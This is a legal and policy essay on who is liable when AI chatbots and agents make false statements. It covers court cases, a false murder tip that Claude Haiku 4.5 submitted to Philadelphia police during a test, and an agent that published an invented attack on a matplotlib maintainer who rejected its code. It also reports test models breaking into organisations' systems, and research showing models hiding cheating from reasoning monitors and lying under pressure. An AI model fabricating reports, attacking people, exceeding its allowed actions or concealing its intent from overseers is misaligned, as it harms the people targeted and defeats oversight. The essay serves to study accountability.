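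Google did not rely on section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. The law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. For that reason, law professor Eugene Volokh considers it a poor fit for sentences that a company's own model wrote (*Can AI Libel You?*, Hoover Institution, 2026).

### After someone reports the falsehood

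In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh argued that a developer that learns of a specific false accusation and does nothing should be liable even to a public figure, because it then knows the statement is false or is reckless about its truth. He also argued that a private person with provable losses should be able to sue over careless design, for example if the system presents invented quotations without checking that they exist.

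The argument about notice is stronger against an AI developer than against a newspaper. A complaint made after a newspaper prints a story can't change what its editors knew when they printed it. A chatbot publishes its statement again each time a user asks, so the company makes each statement after the complaint knowing more than it did before.

| What the responsible people know when the system answers | Category | Who could win in the US |
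|---|---|---|
| The system makes some false statements, and they have taken reasonable precautions | No fault | Nobody |
| The same, but they have left out a reasonable check | Negligence | Private figures |
| Someone has reported this statement with convincing evidence, and they have serious doubts about it but do nothing | Recklessness | Private and public figures |
| They suspect that the report is right and avoid looking into it | Conscious avoidance | Private and public figures |
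| They have confirmed that the statement is false and could stop it, but let it continue | Deliberate | Private and public figures |

A complaint has to be specific to give a developer much reason to doubt a statement. A bare denial gives little, because people also deny accusations that are true. A complaint showing that the cited article does not exist gives more, because an employee can confirm it in a minute.

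Starbuck's letters are not yet in the court record, so it is unclear which statements they identified. Google's AI allegedly repeated the claim about the Capitol riot on four days in August 2025. If the letters mentioned that claim, Google's failure to stop it looks reckless, at least once its staff had had time to act. If the AI first claimed in October that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg, the letters can hardly have mentioned that claim.

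Some false statements are harder to confirm as false than an invented article. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (June 2026) described related suits against Google and xAI by Sergii Grybniak, whom the SEC had charged with breaking securities law. He had settled without admitting anything, under provisions that require only negligence, but the companies' chatbots allegedly described him as having committed fraud. He says they continued to do so after he told the companies. To assess his complaint, an employee would have needed to know which sections of the Securities Act require an intention to deceive.

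### Arguments against liability

Developers rely heavily on their warnings that AI output may be wrong. If such a warning were always enough, people could almost never win these cases, however serious the accusation. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes Volokh's reply that people also know rumour and gossip are unreliable, yet both can do damage and lead to liability. Wolf River's cancelled contracts support his point. Tedone adds that as AI tools become more trusted, readers will find it harder not to treat their answers as fact. A general warning is also a weak defence when the claim concerns one statement that the company already knew was false.

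The technical objection is more serious. A model does not store a false accusation as a sentence that an engineer can delete. Engineers can filter the output, but the model may reword the accusation or invent a different one, as allegedly happened to Starbuck. A developer that responds promptly but misses some versions should therefore not count as reckless, although the technical difficulty does not excuse a developer that does nothing.

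Filters also remove true statements. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when an answer required certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed a bribery scandal but whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal. The block presumably protected Hood, but it also prevented ChatGPT from discussing his work as mayor or anyone else called Brian Hood. A narrower filter could block criminal accusations against a named person unless the system finds a supporting source.

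Volokh himself takes the threat to free speech seriously. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he acknowledges that allowing any such claims will encourage many more, sound or not. A politician could also use complaints to make chatbots stop mentioning a real scandal. The actual malice rule partly guards against this, because a developer is not reckless if it checks a complaint and reasonably concludes that the accusation is true. But checking the complaint costs more than deleting the answer.

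Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that developers may also find a constitutional defence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about how to arrange other people's speech. *Moody* applies poorly when the model has written a new accusation. Even if the model's answer counts as the company's own speech, *Sullivan* already sets out how far the First Amendment protects false statements of fact.

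### Orders without fault in Germany

Under German law, a person can obtain an injunction against an unlawful statement without proving fault, so the court doesn't need to ask what anyone at the company knew. Damages normally require at least negligence.

In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a campaigning organisation. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on X that taxpayers funded Campact, which in fact relies on donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it appeared on Grok's account. xAI faced a fine of up to €250,000 if it allowed the claim to appear again.

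A Munich court went further in 2026 in a case against Google. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2026), Google's AI Overviews had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the court found the summaries were "independent, new, and substantive statements" by Google. The court rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the sources, because the sources did not support the claims. Security Management reports that the court also denied the summaries free speech protection and that Google planned to appeal.

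An injunction suits someone like Wolf River's owner, who mainly needs the false answer to stop before more customers leave. If the order covers one specific claim, it places little burden on a careful developer. But preventing every reworded version of the claim is still technically difficult, and a court that punishes each one could push the company to block the name altogether. German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault, which partly protects a developer that has made a serious effort to comply.

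### False personal data

European data-protection law offers another way to challenge a false statement, even if only one user has seen it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. Neither the duty nor the right depends on fault or on damage to a reputation.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct the date alone. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children, which made the false claim more believable.

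A regulator can order a company to correct or erase false data without finding fault, but it must find fault before imposing a fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It also held that the regulator does not have to show that management knew of the breach or identify who committed it. Holmen would therefore avoid the problem that Starbuck faces in Delaware, where he must prove what particular people at Google knew.

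## When an AI agent makes the statement and nobody reviews it

An AI agent takes actions such as sending messages or filing forms without approval of each step, so unlike a chatbot, it can send a false statement to people who didn't ask it anything. In the lawyers' cases, the court could always question the person who signed, and in *Lnu v. Blanche* signing a brief without reading its citations was itself a breach. When an agent files a form on its own, nobody has signed it. Any fault must lie in what people did earlier, when they set up the agent and decided what it could do, or later, when they could have noticed the statement and corrected it.

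### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, described a real killing and had a form for tips. At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named the street given on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

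Anthropic had banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details or submitting "anything destructive". It had not prohibited submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action, all of which the company says had minimal real-world impact. The police department's system had marked the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and no detective saw it. Nothing Anthropic had built stopped the tip.

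Anthropic found the tip in its records on 28 September. It shut down the testing process that day and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say they heard about the incident on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, when the two sides met. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

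Anthropic's delay in discovering the tip should be judged separately from its delay in telling the police. For 72 days, nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip. For the next nine days, the company knew but did not tell the police. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but it could have asked them to disregard one tip without finishing the review.

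The 72 days are harder to judge. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones like this until last. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, finished by 9 September. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search was for models breaking into real systems, so it could easily have missed a polite message on a public form, if it included that transcript at all.

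Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports that Novaknown relays. If the designers of the July test had known about the May application, leaving form submissions off the list of banned actions would have been reckless. Nothing published suggests that they knew. The August applications are harder to excuse, because by then Anthropic knew that a supposedly contained test could affect outsiders. On 30 July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests.

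### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the project had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it began requiring each change to have a human, in effect a signer, who could show they understood it.

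In February 2026 an AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave agents working on their computers with little supervision. Willison (2026) recounts in *12th February 2026* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice". Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. Much of the rest was speculation about his motives, which is harder to call true or false.

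The person running the agent came forward within days but stayed anonymous. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces part of the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The account does include the line "I did tell it what to say", but that line comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not".

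The agent's settings included the line "Don't stand down". The operator could not say which model had introduced or changed some of the lines, and guessed that they had gradually changed after the agent joined a social network for AI agents. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running. It kept running for six days after publication, and the operator did not explain why.

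The operator called all this a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. This suggests some awareness of danger, since someone who takes that precaution expects that an agent may misbehave, and here it protected only the operator. But a data leak is a different risk from a public attack on a stranger, so the precaution is only suggestive evidence of recklessness.

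The account is also unverified. An anonymous person who had ordered the attack would have good reason to blame the agent, and only the original instructions and logs could show whether the account is true. Responsibility is clearer for the press coverage. Some of it contained AI-invented quotes from Shambaugh, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, and a journalist who publishes a quotation under their own name is in much the same position as a lawyer who signs a brief.

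The table takes the operator's account as true.

| Incident | Role | What the evidence shows | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Staff who configured the test | They banned several risky actions but not form submissions | Negligence; recklessness if they knew of the May visa form |
| Philadelphia | Managers who permitted it | They let a model act on random live sites with nobody approving each step | Negligence |
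| Philadelphia | Staff who could have watched | They had the transcript for 72 days and checked other tests first | Negligence at most |
| Philadelphia | Staff who learned of it | They stopped the test at once, but the police heard nine days later | Knowing delay, with no sign of an aim to deceive |
| Shambaugh | Operator, who configured the agent and permitted it to publish | Told it to blog and to reply without asking | Negligence, possibly recklessness |
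| Shambaugh | Operator, who could have watched and later learned of the post | Heard about the reaction and kept the agent running | At least recklessness about further harm |
| Shambaugh | Companies whose models the agent used | Each could see only part of its activity | No fault shown |

### Whose knowledge counts

Under Pennsylvania law, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that you have none. A person who typed the Philadelphia tip would have committed this crime. But the model that wrote it is not a person, and no employee knew what it was writing. A court also cannot simply treat the model as an employee whose knowledge is attributed to the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

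Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. B2C2's founder, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to offer ether, another cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin per unit whenever it lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange left almost no other offers. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing out some customers' loans, bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. No human saw the trades as they happened.

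Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. That argument required B2C2 to have known of the mistake, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted as B2C2's. The majority chose that of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether, up to the time of the trades, he had known or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. It found that he had not, so B2C2 won.

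The programmer test works tolerably well when a programmer chooses the output, as Boonen did when he picked the number 10. But nobody at Anthropic picked the words "I recall seeing someone", so a court would learn nothing about those words by examining a programmer's state of mind. The trial judge stressed that the trading software was deterministic, always doing exactly what its program specified, and he expected the law to develop for AI that might have "a mind of its own". For today's agents, the test would catch someone who instructs an agent to post fake reviews, but hardly anyone else.

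Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen a mistake immediately. The Philadelphia tip was an obvious falsehood by that test. The test is a fair way to decide whether a bargain should stand, but a much less fair basis for punishment, because it means blaming a company for knowledge that nobody there had.

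Fault is easier to assign to a company once one person there knows the relevant fact. In *Meridian Global Funds v. Securities Commission* (1995), an investment manager bought a large stake in a New Zealand company without his board's knowledge. The law required the buyer to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew it had one. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, held that the manager's knowledge was the company's, because the disclosure rule would otherwise reward boards for being inattentive. On the same reasoning, Anthropic knew about the tip from 28 September, whether or not its directors did. The doctrine does not help establish knowledge during the 72 days before that.

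Some courts have gone further and added together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The First Circuit let the jury combine one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals with another's knowledge of the reporting rule. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to do this under the False Claims Act, because a company could then be liable for fraud even if no employee knew enough to commit it.

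The second decision is the better guide for deliberate falsehood. Combining what two innocent people knew does not show that either of them lied, which is also why the collective finding in *Lacey v. State Farm* was unsatisfactory. Combining knowledge would not have helped in Philadelphia anyway. One employee may have known that the test allowed form submissions and another that it used live sites, but neither knew that a false tip existed, because nobody had read the transcript that recorded it.

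### Ten false statements a day

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 statements a day and the company knows that 0.1% of them are false. It expects ten falsehoods a day but can't tell which statements they will be. If errors are independent, it can be more than 99.99% sure that there will be at least one on any given day.

Whether the company "knows" depends partly on how a rule defines the wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knowingly causes a result if they are practically certain their conduct will cause it, and the company is practically certain that somebody will receive a false statement. But the falsity of a given statement is a circumstance, which a person must be aware of or at least think highly probable, and a one-in-1,000 chance is far too low. Most rules on lying, including the lawyer's duty of candour, concern the circumstance.

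There is still a case for calling it knowledge. If a shopkeeper learned that exactly ten of the 10,000 labels in her stockroom were false and shipped all the goods without finding out which, few people would accept her defence that she did not know any particular label was false. If the company can use the same defence for its agent's statements, it will know less about each statement as it automates more of them.

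But the shopkeeper's false labels already exist, and she could find them by looking, whereas the agent hasn't yet made its false statements and the company would prefer that it never did. Kenneth Simons, a law professor, defended this kind of distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). If it were enough to be nearly certain that some harm would occur across many acts, anyone who repeated a slightly risky activity often enough would become a knowing wrongdoer. A builder who completes enough large projects can be sure that some workers will be hurt, however careful she is. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law similarly suggests that courts treat such certainty as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group.

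Recklessness fits better. The company made one decision, to run the agent, and that decision was nearly certain to produce about ten falsehoods a day. An opponent can object that a one-in-1,000 risk is too small to count, but that is the risk for each statement, and the company did not make 10,000 separate decisions. Whether the risk was unjustifiable depends on how much harm the falsehoods do and what it would cost to prevent them.

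Checking every statement may be impractical. At a minute each, 10,000 statements would take 21 people eight hours. But if only 2% of them accuse a named person of something or go to a public authority, one employee could check those 200 in under three and a half hours. A company that knows its error rate and could make these checks, but doesn't, is reckless about those statements. If it does check them, and only trivial errors remain among the rest, it may not be at fault at all.

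A company may also know that its agent's error rate is much higher on one topic than on average. If all ten falsehoods are among the 20 statements a day that the agent makes about refunds, each of those statements has an even chance of being false. A manager who has seen the errors broken down by topic and lets the agent carry on is close to acting knowingly. A manager who suspects the pattern and tells the analysts not to produce the breakdown is consciously avoiding the truth.

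### Can the agent's own falsehood be sorted?

Some researchers have tried to classify an AI system's statements directly, rather than the fault of the people involved, without settling whether the system has a mind. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard based on the "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The paper chooses this standard over a ban on lying because an outsider can apply it without proving what the system intended.

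The Philadelphia tip easily meets the definition, because a language model has not seen anybody on a street in Philadelphia, and even a small one can infer that. But the definition does not establish whether the falsehood was worse than negligent. It also describes the system's performance rather than the care its developer took, so a careful developer's system can still produce a negligent falsehood.

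To detect lies, researchers compare a model's answers under pressure to mislead with its answers when that pressure is absent. The best-known test of this kind, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), first uses neutral questions to establish what a model consistently treats as true. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide. The test counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answers, and as an inaccuracy if it repeats a sincere error. Many models that did well on factual accuracy lied readily under pressure, and larger models were more accurate without being more honest.

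If someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, in a neutral setting, whether it had ever seen a person near that street, it would presumably say no, so the tip would count as a lie by this method. But actors and novelists also say things they believe to be false, without intending to deceive. Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". Bot Mutiny reports two details that support this and make the tip look more like filler than a plan to deceive detectives. The page contained no description of the killer for anyone to match, and the model left the name and contact fields blank while asking the police to contact it.

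Lie detectors for AI models have trouble with cases like this. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested existing detectors on more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when whether the model was lying could not be determined from the transcript alone.

A lie differs from filler in its purpose, and a few researchers have defined purpose in terms of behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) treats an outcome as intended if it explains why the system chose its action. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the system would no longer have a reason to act as it did.

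This suggests an experiment for each incident. An investigator could rerun the Philadelphia test many times, telling the model in half of the runs that nobody reads the form. If it submitted the tip just as often, influencing the police was probably not why it did so. For MJ Rathbun, the investigator could tell the agent in half of the runs that matplotlib would accept its code whatever it did. If the hostile posts then disappeared, they were probably a means of getting the code accepted. Both experiments need the original model and settings, but MJ Rathbun's operator had switched models and lost track of who had changed the settings. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

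In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that liability should not depend on an AI program's intentions, because it has none. They argue that rules requiring intention would let companies escape responsibility by using software where they once used people. They think the law should instead judge the conduct by objective standards and hold the people behind the program responsible.

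They are right that no finding about the software can settle who deserves a penalty. If the experiment showed that MJ Rathbun's post was a means to an end, the operator would be no guiltier of lying than before. But the results can be evidence of what people knew. A company that tests an agent, finds that it lies to achieve its goals, and releases it unchanged knows about the risk. So the sorting is worth doing before deployment, when the results can change what somebody knows.

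### What written reasoning proves

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a transcript of it looks like the chat logs that investigators hope to find as evidence of a lawyer's intent. If an agent had written "the police will believe a witness" before submitting the tip, few people would accept that the tip was filler.

Silence in a model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Those models are old now. Training can also make the problem worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass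 by cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. Google reported a similar effect in October 2026, after it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

Anyone who read only these models' reasoning would have thought they were becoming more honest. An investigator therefore has to know how the developer trained a model before treating clean reasoning as evidence in anyone's favour. A developer that deliberately penalised incriminating reasoning would be doing something like telling staff not to put their doubts in writing, and its clean transcripts would deserve about as much trust as those employees' files.

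The developer usually holds the transcripts and the training records, and it has an interest in how people interpret them. Anthropic's account of the Philadelphia tip is plausible, and the company said its view "may change with further analysis". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

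## Choosing accountability rules for AI agents

Nobody read the Philadelphia tip before the agent sent it, so a court looking for a careless signer would not have found one. For such statements, lawmakers can make a named person vouch for what the agent produces, judge how carefully the company using the agent chose and supervised it, or make a company pay for the harm even if it was careful. They can also require records and prompt corrections, which would support any of the other rules.

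To compare these options, consider the company whose agent makes 10,000 statements a day, ten of them false. Suppose it sells household appliances and each false statement costs a customer $200, perhaps because the company refuses a refund the agent promised. An employee can check a statement for $0.50. These figures are illustrative.

### A named person who certifies

When the Ninth Circuit suspended the two lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*, it also ordered every lawyer at the firm to attach a statement made under penalty of perjury to each filing for two years. The signer must disclose whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, name the tool. The signer must also certify that they have personally reviewed the filing and that all its citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

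Demir notes that Texas has proposed a similar rule, under which everyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The Texas wording looks broader because it covers holdings. A lawyer who cites a real case for an invented holding could still truthfully say that the case exists.

Like Nebraska's certificate, these rules require the signer to describe her own conduct. If she certifies that she has reviewed a brief she never opened, the certificate is a deliberate falsehood, even if she was only negligent in citing the case. The terms "deliberate", "reckless" and "negligent" keep their ordinary meanings.

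Agents do not change much for court filings. An agent could write and upload a brief, but the appeal rules would still require a lawyer or a party to sign it, and that person would answer for the contents.

At the appliance company, by contrast, one employee certifying 10,000 statements in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. She would be a "rubberstamp", like the local counsel in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, except that he could have read the filings. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a job a "moral crumple zone" because the person in it absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls. The company could hire enough people to read everything, at $5,000 a day, but the agent would then only be writing drafts.

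A better version would require a manager to certify the system. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports and the controls behind them, and a knowingly false certificate can be a crime. A manager at the appliance company could certify every quarter that she has read the agent's error figures for each topic and that the required checks took place. If she had told her analysts not to produce those figures, she could not truthfully sign.

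Such a certificate would not prove everything the manager knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley, blamed subordinates for a huge accounting fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The certificate should therefore cover what she did rather than what she believed about the agent's accuracy.

### Reasonable care by the deployer

Under the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour, a court would examine the company's own conduct. It would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested the agent's answers about refunds, required approval before the agent promised one, or stopped using it after complaints.

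*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains why the methods employers use to control workers, such as pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, may not work on AI agents. An AI agent does not work for wages, and it may act too fast for a manager to follow and for reasons the manager can't interpret. A careful deployer therefore has to rely mostly on testing the agent and limiting what it can do before deploying it.

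The company knows that about ten customers a day will receive a false answer, which is enough foresight for negligence even if it could not have predicted any particular falsehood. Negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm they might cause, not its exact details. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also disputes the common claim that the legal requirement of causation cannot be met because AI is unpredictable.

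The harder problem is how much checking to require. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

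Reading all 10,000 statements would cost the appliance company $5,000 a day and prevent $2,000 of harm, so Hand's test does not require it. But suppose the company can identify the riskiest 5%, such as answers about refunds and safety. Checking those 500 statements costs $250. If the check catches eight of the ten falsehoods, it prevents $1,600 of harm, so the company is negligent if it skips the check. Reading the other 9,500 would cost another $4,750 to prevent the remaining $400 of harm, so the test does not require it.

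Better software could soon raise the standard. Every model in Demir's test of legal citations cost less than $1 per 1,000 questions, so checking all the company's statements might cost less than $10. Reviewing false alarms would cost far more. The most cautious model avoided giving a wrong answer to 70% of the questions that had no right answer, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had one. A checker with the same rates would catch seven of the company's ten falsehoods but also flag about 2,600 true statements, and paying employees to read those would cost $1,300. If a later checker flagged only 2% of true statements, the reading would cost about $100, and few companies could justify not using the checker.

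This approach keeps negligence as a basis for fault and allows more serious findings. A company that never thought about refund answers is negligent, while one that saw the error figures and decided to save the $250 is reckless. But a claimant has to prove what a reasonable company would have done, and Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he offered no such evidence. Even a claimant with good evidence gets nothing if the company did the check and missed the falsehood.

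### Payment without fault

After the company makes the sensible check, two customers a day still lose $200 each, or $146,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate them. It chose to use the agent and keeps the savings, and it can spread the cost over its prices more easily than one customer can absorb a $200 loss.

The table assumes that every customer with a valid claim brings it. Under negligence, a company that makes no checks pays only for the eight falsehoods that a reasonable check would have caught.

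| Daily checks | Cost of checking | Harm that remains | Company's total cost under negligence | Company's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| Riskiest 5% | $250 | $400 | $250 | $650 |
| All statements | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Strict liability would not make this company read everything, because the cheapest choice is the same under both rules, but it could change whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the company $500 a day over having staff answer the questions, and customers are otherwise just as well served. With the 5% check, the company gains $250 a day under negligence, although it and its customers together lose $150. Under strict liability, the company would bear that $150 loss itself and stop using the agent. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that a negligence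 rule controls how carefully people do something but doesn't make them consider whether to do so much of it.

Strict liability also rewards precautions that no outsider knows about. If an engineer finds a $50 filter that would catch one of the two remaining falsehoods, installing it would save the company $150 a day under strict liability. Under negligence, it would save nothing unless a court was likely to learn that the filter existed.

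The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) makes the related argument that victims cannot prove negligence hidden inside an AI laboratory. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants developers of the most advanced models to pay for catastrophic harm even when they are not at fault. Its *Strict liability model bill* (2026) would not help the appliance customers, whose losses are far from catastrophic, but they face the same difficulty proving negligence.

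Few people will sue over $200, which weakens both negligence and strict liability rules. The 5% check saves the company money only if more than about one in six customers with a valid claim bring it, since one-sixth of $1,600 is about $270. That threshold is the same under both rules, but strict liability helps by making claims cheaper to bring, because customers need no evidence of carelessness. Class actions would also help. The institute's bill allows them and prohibits companies from forcing victims into private arbitration.

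The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful technology. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply holds if the company is also paid for the benefits its agent provides. The agent's 9,990 true answers may save customers hours on the telephone, but the company may not be able to charge for the time saved. A company that pays for all the harm and is paid for only part of the benefit will use agents too little. The objection is weak for refund promises, which the company could stop the agent from making, and stronger for a free service that answers medical questions at night.

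American constitutional law sets another limit. *Gertz* requires a claimant to show some fault to recover for defamation, at least on matters of public concern. A state could probably hold the appliance company liable without fault for a false refund promise, but not for an agent's false accusation against a politician.

A milder rule would borrow vicarious liability from employment law, where an employer usually has to pay when an employee carelessly harms someone at work, even if the employer itself was careful. A company would have to pay for its AI agent's false statement if a human employee would have been careless to say the same thing. It would owe compensation if the agent invented a refund policy, but not if the agent accurately repeated a supplier's price list that turned out to be wrong. The "negligent falsehood" proposed in *Truthful AI* could serve as the test. Vicarious liability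 seems the fairest general rule for ordinary customer losses, because it would compensate most victims without making the company guarantee every fact.

### Small companies and their suppliers

A shop whose agent makes 100 statements a day, with the same error rate, would produce one falsehood about every ten days, or about three a month. That is too few to show which topics are risky after a month. The developer may see errors from thousands of shops. Strict liability for deployers alone would therefore put the cost on a business that knows little about the agent's mistakes and cannot retrain the model.

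With the 5% check, the remaining harm averages four cents a statement, or about $1,460 a year for the shop, which looks manageable. The danger is a single very expensive error, such as a false assurance that a heater is safe to leave on overnight. A shop that cannot pay a large award also has less reason to guard against one, because it can lose only what it owns. Compulsory insurance would protect victims, and an insurer with many clients could learn which agents make the most mistakes.

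Contracts can make the shop's position worse. CEPA's *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, a commentary from an American think tank, warns that foreign developers will use waivers to shift liability to European businesses. The Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes voiding contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others. Under the bill, a victim could also recover the whole loss from a developer, distributor or deployer, and each party's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm.

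The AI LEAD Act, a US bill from 2025, would protect deployers more directly. According to the National Law Review, they could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. This goes too far when the deployer caused the problem. A shop that forgets to give its agent the new refund policy is better placed than the developer to prevent the resulting error, and should pay for it.

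A customer usually knows which shop misled her but not which company built the model. The deployer should therefore compensate her first, then recover the money from the developer if the model contradicted accurate information the deployer had supplied. A contract can reasonably settle how the loss is divided between the developer and a large bank that negotiated its own terms, but a small shop that clicked "accept" needs a rule it cannot waive by contract.

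### Logs, identification and correction

Liability rules don't help a victim who can't find out whose agent misled her. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to sue because the agent's operator stayed anonymous. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could work like a car's number plate. Strangers would see only a code, but a court could order the registry to reveal the operator. This would protect people who use agents to publish lawful criticism anonymously, as long as courts required evidence of harm before ordering disclosure.

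The appliance company should log what the agent said, to whom, and which model and instructions it was using. If one customer complains about an invented refund policy, the company can search for everyone else who received the same answer. The EU's AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough to find the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic discovered after 72 days.

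Companies have a reason to keep poor logs, since good ones can prove that they knew about a problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documentation reduces the exposure of responsible developers, which is true when the documents show that the developers took care. A company with something to hide will still prefer not to have such records. Courts could counter this by presuming fault when a deployer cannot produce logs the law required it to keep. Logs also contain customers' private details, so the law should limit how long companies keep them and who can read them.

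The Ninth Circuit has said that a lawyer who files a hallucination must correct it by immediately notifying the court and the opponent, describing the kind of error and disclosing how it happened. In another case, Sethi filed a notice that listed two invented citations as "errors" and supplied real ones. The court found this inadequate because replacing an invented case does not correct the earlier claim that it was real.

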